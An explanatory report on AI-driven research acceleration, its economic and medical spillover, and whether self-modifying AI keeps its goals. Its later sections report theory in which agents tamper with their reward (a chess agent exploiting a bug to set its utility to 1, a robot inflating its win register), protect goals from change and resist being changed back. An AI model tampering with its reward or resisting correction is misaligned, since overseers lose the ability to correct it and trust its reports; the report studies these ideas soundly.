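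A software-only intelligence explosion, with chips held fixed, is plausible if the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and the extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion would happen only if each advance made later ones so much easier that a fixed group of human researchers could start one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

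Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor from staff numbers, wages and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58. But experiments become more expensive as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models, instead of raw computing, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data can therefore imply either that computing is fairly easy to replace or that it is irreplaceable.

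The data are also poor. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed the same over time, but if it changed, the error could badly distort the second estimate.

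METR's assessment is some evidence against a very strict computing limit. If computing capped research effort at twice its old level, faster researchers alone could not have produced the 2.5- to 3-fold gain in algorithmic progress that Cotra infers. But her estimate might be too high, or Anthropic might have increased its research computing, as Tadepalli suspects.

### Training compute and data

A good idea may also need a larger training run before it helps. According to work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Cunningham's team cites, algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. In the extreme, better algorithms would help only up to a limit set by the available computing. An AI system could then discover excellent algorithms but be unable to use them until someone built more data centres.

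Companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing might look for different ones, as university laboratories already do. We can't tell from the historical record how well that would work, because the leading companies have never had to stop increasing their computing. The computing used to train notable models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Limits on power and money could slow that growth, and so could local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

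Data could also run short. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering bad text out of training data gives mostly a one-time gain, but AI systems can also help make practice tasks for later stages of training, and this source may be easier to expand. Other researchers think most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage would matter less. A shortage would probably matter most in subjects where no program can easily check an answer.

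### Human judgement

If AI speeds up every part of research except one, that part increasingly limits the overall pace. Choosing which problems to work on may be such a part, because running more copies of an AI system will not necessarily lead to better choices.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises standard growth models for treating a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing. Improving efficiency doesn't remove a bottleneck caused by tasks that AI can't do.

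*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that the need for judgement will slow AI research less than it slows mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mainly want training methods that work. Current systems are very persistent and good at combining ideas from different fields, which may be enough to find many such methods. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February 2026.

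The increase is large, but people usually start with the work that is easiest to hand over, so the rest may take longer. Patel also assumes that many useful combinations of known ideas are left to find.

### Diminishing returns

In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, METR tested how soon AI agents run out of improvements. People and agents both tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each further 1% of speed cost roughly $2,500 in human work. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run, and a better model might make more progress before levelling off.

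The rest of a system can also limit the gains from improving one part. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing needed falls only to 50.5% of its old level, because the other stage has not changed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", periods of rapid progress that end when improving the easy component further makes little difference.

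Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025) estimates higher returns. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts the return to research above 1. In the simplest models, a return above 1 is enough for acceleration to sustain itself once AI can do all of the research, because each gain in efficiency lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the return at exactly 1, which is the threshold.

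These simple models assume that more researchers can usefully work at the same time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges that assumption. If one experiment depends on the result of another, the two can't run at the same time, so adding a second team doesn't get them done sooner.

METR's note argues that none of these bottlenecks has strong enough evidence behind it to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The note does not show that such an acceleration is likely, and several moderate bottlenecks could together prevent one even if no single bottleneck would.

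### Money, chips and economic growth

Over a longer period, better AI can help fund more of the computing it needs. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes two feedback loops, which they model in full in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In the technological loop, AI improves algorithms and chips, which lead to better AI. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more chips and research.

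The loops reinforce each other, so growth can become explosive even when neither loop would be enough alone. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, the model's threshold for explosive growth would be only 13% of tasks, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in producing ordinary goods, because returns to hardware research have historically diminished much more slowly.

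The 13% figure rests on the generous assumption that tasks only people can do never hold back output. If they did, each additional AI worker would add less than the last. Davidson and colleagues show that explosive growth could still happen if automation spread to new tasks quickly enough, but the threshold would be higher. Even above the threshold, an explosion might take many decades. But in one illustrative calculation without bottlenecks, full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

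Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with higher odds are also slower, since a company can change its software in days but needs years to build a chip factory.

A single company can run a version of the economic loop, without any visible change in the wider economy, by selling access to a better model and buying more chips with the revenue. Investors currently pay for most of the leading companies' spending in the hope of later profits, so a loss of confidence could weaken this loop even if the technology kept improving.

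### The length of each cycle

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, describes the same threshold in a way that also shows how fast the loop can run. It uses a reproduction number similar to the one used for epidemics. This number is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of the improvement grow with each cycle if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

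In the simplest version, more chips and researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company could therefore progress very rapidly while the number is below 1, or pass 1 before anyone noticed progress accelerating.

The length of each cycle limits how quickly gains can multiply. If each cycle multiplies the effect of an improvement by 1.5, and a new system takes half a year to build, test and put to work, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, even with unlimited research staff. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also gives cycle length, which it calls "generation time", a central role. It finds that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that some forms of growth are faster than exponential but never reach infinity in finite time.

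Burtsev simulated feedback of different strengths, using illustrative parameters. These were chosen so that, without feedback, AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad human-level competence, after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Feedback that always stays below the threshold brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. With the strongest feedback, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. In every case the reproduction number eventually falls as the current approach to AI nears its limits, although a new approach could raise it again.

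Several laboratories can also pass the threshold together even if none passes it alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.8 and gain another 0.3 from the other's improvements. Their combined number is 1.1. Even good measurements from one laboratory could therefore miss feedback that runs through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs.

### What to measure

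The most useful missing number is how much each new model adds to research effort. A company could estimate it by randomly giving some research teams the newest model and others an older one, with the same computing power for experiments. It would need to compare research results, such as reductions in the cost of training, rather than lines of code or staff estimates. Repeating the test with each release would show whether the gain per index point was rising.

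To find out how far computing limits research, a company could randomly vary both the number of researchers and the computing that each team gets. This would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, such as varying the number of AI agents instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

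Estimating the return to research requires ordinary accounting data more than experiments. Outsiders have little reliable data on how much computing has been used to train models since 2024, or on how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the agents' share. Using Burtsev's model also requires knowing how long it takes for an improvement to be used in later research, and what share of AI-produced improvements end up in the next system.

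If the gain per index point stayed above the threshold for several releases, while computing power for experiments grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. If the gain fell as agents used up the easy improvements, the present speedup would probably be temporary. The companies already hold much of the data needed to check this.

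## How much of the improvement would reach people's lives?

An AI system that became far better at AI research would not automatically produce medicines or raise incomes. Those also depend on experiments, factories, regulators and customers, which may speed up much less. Large gains will probably come first in subjects where a computer can check the answer, and will take longer where people have to wait for results.

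### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop in AI research requires only that AI systems be good at improving AI. In one version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues therefore let only narrow capabilities, such as finding better algorithms, feed back into the loop. Broad capabilities raise economic output but have no effect on the loop. So AI research could accelerate while the rest of the economy changed little.

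Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how strongly they respond to better algorithms, and on whether that response weakens over time. Suppose the total elasticity for AI research is 1.1, just above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.3%. Once efficiency has risen a hundredfold, it is growing 1.58 times as fast as it was at the start, but broad capabilities are growing only 0.4 times as fast as they were.

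The response could weaken because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while practical work may need data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their clean split is a strong simplification. They think an acceleration could also extend to much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and might later spread to other work.

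### Amodei's forecast

The best-known case for a fast spillover into medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He assumes that someone has built the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects biology to then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The AI would work as a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments and directs robots or human staff to run them, as well as analysing the data.

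Amodei argues that major discoveries, made about once a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. They are usually new ways to measure or alter living things. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Because many discoveries don't depend on each other, researchers could pursue them at the same time.

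These examples are weaker evidence than they look. CRISPR is obviously useful now, but in the 1980s it was one of countless odd facts about bacteria, and nobody knows how many of the others would have led nowhere. The same people may keep succeeding partly because early success brings money and good laboratories. Discoveries may also become harder to find, as they have in many industries.

Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because experiments take time and some discoveries need earlier ones. In 2026 his company, Anthropic, put more weight on such delays. It wrote that recursive self-improvement could bring many of the benefits in Amodei's essay, "quickly in some domains", but that more intelligence cannot bring an election forward or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. It expects bottlenecks to set the pace of change most people feel,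 even if AI research runs as fast as its computers allow.

### The arithmetic of drug development

Anthropic's argument applies Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the total gain. Suppose AI speeds up the work that takes 80% of a drug's development time by a factor of 100 and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Development would then take 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the original time, making the whole process about 4.8 times faster. A ten-year project would take about 2.1 years, including two years for the unchanged part.

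Speeding up the fast part further would hardly help, because the total gain cannot exceed fivefold unless the slow part also speeds up. To reach the tenfold gain in Amodei's forecast, the slow part would have to become more than twice as fast.

Amodei argues that clinical trials could be much faster. Many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, but those trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus.

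Rare harms are no easier to find when a drug is highly effective. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient out of 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If a harm takes ten years to appear, researchers have to follow patients for ten years to observe it, however capable the drug's designer is.

Amdahl's law limits how quickly a single drug can be developed, but an AI system could develop hundreds at once. Even if each still took two years, far more would arrive every year. The limit would then be the number of trials that hospitals, patients and regulators could handle. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark says that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates, and asks how to expand that capacity in advance.

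### Weak links in the economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen in proportion. A computer can process data almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such steps "weak links" because they limit output no matter how much the other steps improve.

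Jones estimates that an infinite supply of software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of its economy. In another of his illustrative calculations, described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labor, which is about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%.

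These results depend on the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks in the economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a standard formula. If a share *s* of the economy becomes unlimited and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1 − *s*) to the power −σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. The table shows the results for three values of σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Unlimited software (2% of the economy) | Unlimited cognitive labor (50%) |
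|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% more output | 19% more output |
| 0.5 | 2% more output | twice the output |
| 0.8 | 8% more output | 16 times the output |

Free software has little effect in any of these cases, but the effect of free mental work ranges from modest to enormous. The gains would also be larger if people whose work AI took over moved into the remaining tasks. The weak-link argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that better software alone will transform the economy, but it is much less decisive about AI that can do all mental work.

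Jones and Tonetti also simulated future economic growth. If automation continues roughly as in the past, output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. In every case they consider, though, the growth rate rises to at least 5% a year within 75 years. They call the numbers "very preliminary", partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had already taken over.

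In a faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. They disagree partly about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, which past growth rates can't settle.

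Most forecasters are closer to Jones. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies. The median member of each group expects substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasts are about 2%.

Jones adds that weak links may bring the dangers sooner while delaying the benefits. Most links have to improve before the economy speeds up, but damage to just one can cause a disaster. An AI system that excelled only at software could help a criminal attack the financial system long before anyone used it to cure a disease.

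### Mathematics, software and medicine

Mathematics has very few weak links. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same day, Andrew Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that two independently written checking programs had accepted the proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes.

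The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis. The second check matters because a computer will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Few people outside mathematics will notice any difference in their lives, though. Even within mathematics, number theorists had already worked out many of the consequences by assuming the hypothesis was true.

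Software is also easy to test, but more people have to work on it before anyone benefits. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) covers a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究* ("Research from MIT and Wharton", 2026) covers an earlier version of the study, which followed 100,000 developers. With agents working alongside them, developers produced 741% more lines of code, but proposed only 65% more changes and made 20% more releases.

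More new apps also appeared in the app stores from mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Counting releases may understate the benefit, because one release can contain many improvements. But if the extra apps had been very useful, people would probably have used new apps more.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between the code that AI produces and the human work that follows. This is direct evidence for a weak link, although it covers only one industry and the tools of the past few years. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same kind of bottleneck at 718 firms, where code reviews took longer and more proposed changes needed revision after the firms adopted AI agents. If AI takes over more of the reviewing, as it has begun to do at Anthropic, the estimate would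 be a poor guide to the future.

Medicine provides the clearest example of a delay that computing can't remove. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. The software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and marked suspicious areas.

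Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists, and raised no more false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to substantially more interval cancers, which are cancers that a screening misses and doctors find before the next one. It did not, with 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The 12% lower rate with AI could be due to chance.

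The researchers had to wait up to two years after screening to count interval cancers. The first women joined in April 2021, and the full results appeared in January 2026. By then the software that had read the scans was at least three years old. A medical AI that modified itself every month would have changed dozens of times during such a trial, and regulators would have to decide whether the results still applied to the latest version.

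### Longer lives and better minds

The mammography trial is good evidence that AI can already improve health care, but it measured cancers rather than deaths, and earlier treatment is far from radical enhancement. The progress in mathematics and software isn't evidence that AI can help people live longer or think better than any human can now. In his essay, Amodei predicts longer healthy lives and better mental health, and suggests that the next generation may "be able to live as long as they want". This forecast is based on what AI might discover, and no trial results support it yet.

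A treatment for ageing would be especially slow to test. A trial in 80-year-olds could detect a fall in the death rate within a few years, but it could not show whether people who start at 40 would live to 130. Researchers could instead measure something that changes sooner, such as signs of ageing in the blood, but they would first need evidence that improving those signs makes people live longer. Amodei recognises the problem and hopes AI will develop better animal and cell models, or even simulations, that predict what happens in people. Researchers will still need to check those predictions against how long people actually live.

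Tests can detect a change in memory or concentration within weeks, so an AI system could try and refine many treatments in the time that one longevity trial takes. Safety would still take years to establish. The standard would also be higher than for most medicines, because a healthy person has much more to lose than a patient with dementia, who may reasonably accept a serious risk for a modest benefit.

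Large gains of this kind are possible even if economic growth is slow. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. GDP would capture little of that benefit, and a cheap cure could reduce GDP at first by replacing expensive treatment. Jones's forecasts for growth and Amodei's for biology could therefore both be right.

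If people wait for trial results, enhancement will probably come gradually, one treatment at a time, which would weaken Agar's objection to it. But many people alive today would die before a longevity drug was fully tested, so they would have a strong reason to take it early.

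## Would a system that rewrites itself keep its goals?

Self-modifying AI can help people only if its later versions still work towards what people wanted from the first one. Theorists have good reasons to expect that an ideally rational agent would protect its goals when it rewrites itself. Those reasons are much weaker for systems that make mistakes or whose goals nobody wrote down, and both are true of today's AI systems.

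### Omohundro's argument

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently capable AI system would try to protect its goals from change. Suppose an agent's only goal is to win chess games, and it could rewrite itself to care about checkers instead. It would then play checkers and win fewer chess games. Because the agent judges the rewrite by its current goal, it declines. The argument applies equally to sensible and absurd goals.

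Omohundro states the argument in terms of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. After that one small change, everything the agent did would work against its original purpose. He therefore expects capable systems to study themselves closely before they change anything.

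He also lists three exceptions. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for storing a different function. It might save storage by deleting parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more realistic. An agent could give itself a desire for revenge and show its new code to a rival. Taking revenge would leave the agent worse off, but the rival would now believe the threat and might not attack.

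### Judging the future by the present goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. At each step in the paper's model, the agent acts on the world and chooses the utility function, or the policy (its rule for choosing actions), that it will use at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time, which overstates what a real system could do.

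Whether the goal survives depends on how the agent scores its options. Suppose that keeping the present goal leads to a future worth 10 by that goal, while switching to a new goal leads to a future worth 1 by the present goal but 100 by the new one.

| Type of agent | Score for keeping the goal | Score for switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10 | 1 | Keeps it |
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Switches |
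| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Could do either |

The realistic agent foresees how the switch would change its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. The hedonistic agent judges each future by the goal it would have at that time. The ignorant agent uses its present goal but wrongly assumes it would keep acting as before, so it sees no difference between switching and not switching. If it happens to switch, its future is worth 1.

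The value of an action is the expected value of *u* + γ*V*, where *u* is the utility of the next step, *V* is the value of everything after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The realistic agent calculates both *u* and *V* with its present utility function, and calculates *V* assuming it will follow its new policy. The hedonistic agent uses the next utility function for *u*. The ignorant agent calculates *V* as if it would keep following its old policy.

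The best change a hedonistic agent can make is to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the top score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility permanently to 1. After that it has no reason to play chess, and it may care only about preventing anyone from changing it back. A realistic agent that found the same bug would leave it alone, because using it would make its future self stop trying to win.

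The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. Bill Hibbard gave an earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but he assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Under that assumption, even an ignorant agent leaves its goal alone, because it sees no gain in changing it. Everitt and colleagues dropped the assumption and showed that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

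They concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they defined these agents to value the original goal and to foresee their own changes. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what designers have to build in. It also shows that designers need not punish self-modification, and punishing it would discourage useful changes such as faster code. Omohundro doubts that a ban would work anyway, because an agent averse to editing its own code could build another program to do the work.

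A stable utility function does not guarantee good behaviour, however. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the information that reaches its utility function, for instance by making the chess program report wins that never happened. Omohundro describes a robot that keeps its count of wins in a register. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number directly, without playing or changing its goal.

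### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also judges each change by its present utility function, but it requires a proof. *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program with two parts. One acts on the world by any ordinary method, and the other searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code and utility function, and whatever is known about its environment.

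The search produces pairs of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof that running the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. As soon as the program finds a valid proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching and may find something better later. A proof that it should switch now must therefore cover those later opportunities too. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available overall, given the axioms and the initial search method. For example, a machine with a 100-year lifetime might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware.

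The machine can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. This protects the goal, but pursuing the goal may not require much intelligence. Schmidhuber notes that if the machine could earn the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, it might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

Useful proofs are rarely available. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some changes that would help. Other proofs exist but would take too long to find. In practice the axioms are probably the biggest difficulty, because nobody has exact facts about a language model, its users and their future requests. If an axiom is false, the machine can make a harmful rewrite even when its proof is valid.

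Schmidhuber suggests using axioms that hold only with some probability, and argues that where no proof exists, people can't do much either. He underrates testing, which worked well for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Proofs of narrower claims are becoming practical. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system that accepts a change to itself only if the change comes with a proof that Lean, a proof checker, can verify. A language model can propose both, and nobody has to trust the model, because Lean would reject a faulty proof.

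In Amin's example, the system modifies its interpreter, the program that runs other programs. One change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that "2 3 4" gives 24. The system accepts this change because the proof shows that programs that already worked still give the same results. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The method can preserve a stated property through any number of changes, but it doesn't show that a change is useful. "Still does what people want" is also much harder to write as a theorem than "old programs still give the same results".

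### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that relied on proofs would have trouble with its successors even if it had perfect axioms and unlimited time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft and called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in a formal system, T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same system. It can't list everything the successor will do, so it tries to prove that all of the successor's actions will be safe:

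1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. The agent therefore needs to know that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
3. The agent itself reasons in T, so T has to establish that its own proofs are reliable. In general, this means proving "if T proves P, then P is true" for every statement P.
4. Let P be "0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, the sentence in step 3 now amounts to "T never proves that 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent.
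5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. T therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

The agent needs to trust only statements about safety, not every statement P, but Löb's theorem rules out even this limited trust. It states that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can already prove P.

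The theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove P, because otherwise P would be true. It can also prove that if T does not prove P, adding "P is false" causes no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction, T must already prove P.

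To prove that every action the successor approves is safe, T would therefore have to prove that every possible action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

The agent can avoid the obstacle for a while by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor. If it adds to T an axiom that T's proofs are reliable, it can trust a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can trust only a successor that uses a still weaker system. An agent that starts with ten layers of such axioms runs out after ten generations.

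No AI company approves rewrites by formal proof, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't limit current systems. But it shows that even an agent that never makes a logical error cannot fully verify a successor that reasons the same way.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares addressed the wider problem of how an agent can trust a smarter successor in a technical report, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New report* (2015). They called the problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict every decision of a smarter successor would already be as smart as the successor, so it needs another basis for trust.

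Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. People could not predict its exact moves, but they knew how it searched possible games and that it was trying to win. Similarly, an agent can reason about all of its successor's actions at once without specifying any of them. The agent in the Löbian argument reasoned this way, but it demanded certainty.

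Probabilities may offer a way round the problem. An agent that is 99.9% confident in its successor's reasoning might find the successor worth building without any proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents reasoning this way would keep their properties. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some results of this kind in *Understanding Trust*. They define a set of properties as one that "tiles" if an agent with those properties would have no motive to change them in its later self.

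An agent that keeps the same utility function may still want to change how it makes decisions. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary decision-maker refuses. If it knew about the game beforehand, it would have a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

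Updateless decision theory removes this reason, because an agent following it chooses whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole plan at once. For any plan that includes a self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then act as the altered robot would have. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the two plans are equally good.

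They find this proof unsatisfying because an agent that has decided everything in advance never has to trust its later self. Another version lets the agent decide on one action at a time, but it needs much stronger assumptions. It assumes that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent knows how valuable its future choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

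Demski and colleagues look to logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, for a more realistic account. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner immediately sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot represent an agent that is unsure what its own later calculations will show. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and revises them as it computes. These probabilities work like prices in a betting market, and no simple, efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. The method lets an agent hold reasonable beliefs about its own future reasoning, as a tiling theorem requires.

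It has not yet led to such a theorem. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent would act on commitments based on those probabilities. The inductor also assigns probabilities to only a limited number of statements at any time, too few to include a full description of its own beliefs. Demski and colleagues propose repairs, but expect even the improved results to be "woefully unrealistic".

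### Agents that make mistakes

Most of these results assume an agent that always finds the best option by its own standards. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak showed that the reassuring theorem of Everitt and colleagues fails for agents that sometimes choose a slightly worse action. Such an agent's performance can worsen exponentially as it modifies itself, and if it began with the right goals, it can gradually lose them. Other imperfections, such as an inaccurate model of the world, caused harm that did not grow over time.

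One minor error can become serious when an agent modifies itself. Suppose an agent values each step 10% less than the one before, and sometimes makes choices that lose up to 0.01 of value by its own reckoning. A loss of 0.67 that lies forty steps ahead counts as just under 0.01 today, so the agent might make a change to itself that causes it. Without self-modification, the agent would choose again at the fortieth step with its original goal and ability, and could avoid most of the loss, but after the change a worse agent makes that choice.

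Real models already make mistakes of this sort, as the 9-billion-parameter model did when Fan and colleagues let it edit its own weights. A system that keeps earlier versions of itself, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, can undo the damage, but only if the evaluator detects it.

### Better scores and worse learning

A change that raises an agent's score can make it a worse learner. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility–learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They ask when a self-modifying learner still reliably does about as well on new cases as on those it has seen.

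The answer depends on capacity, measured here by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of models can sort into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines on a flat surface, it is three. A family with a very high capacity can fit almost any data, including random errors, so a good fit is little evidence that a model will do well on new cases.

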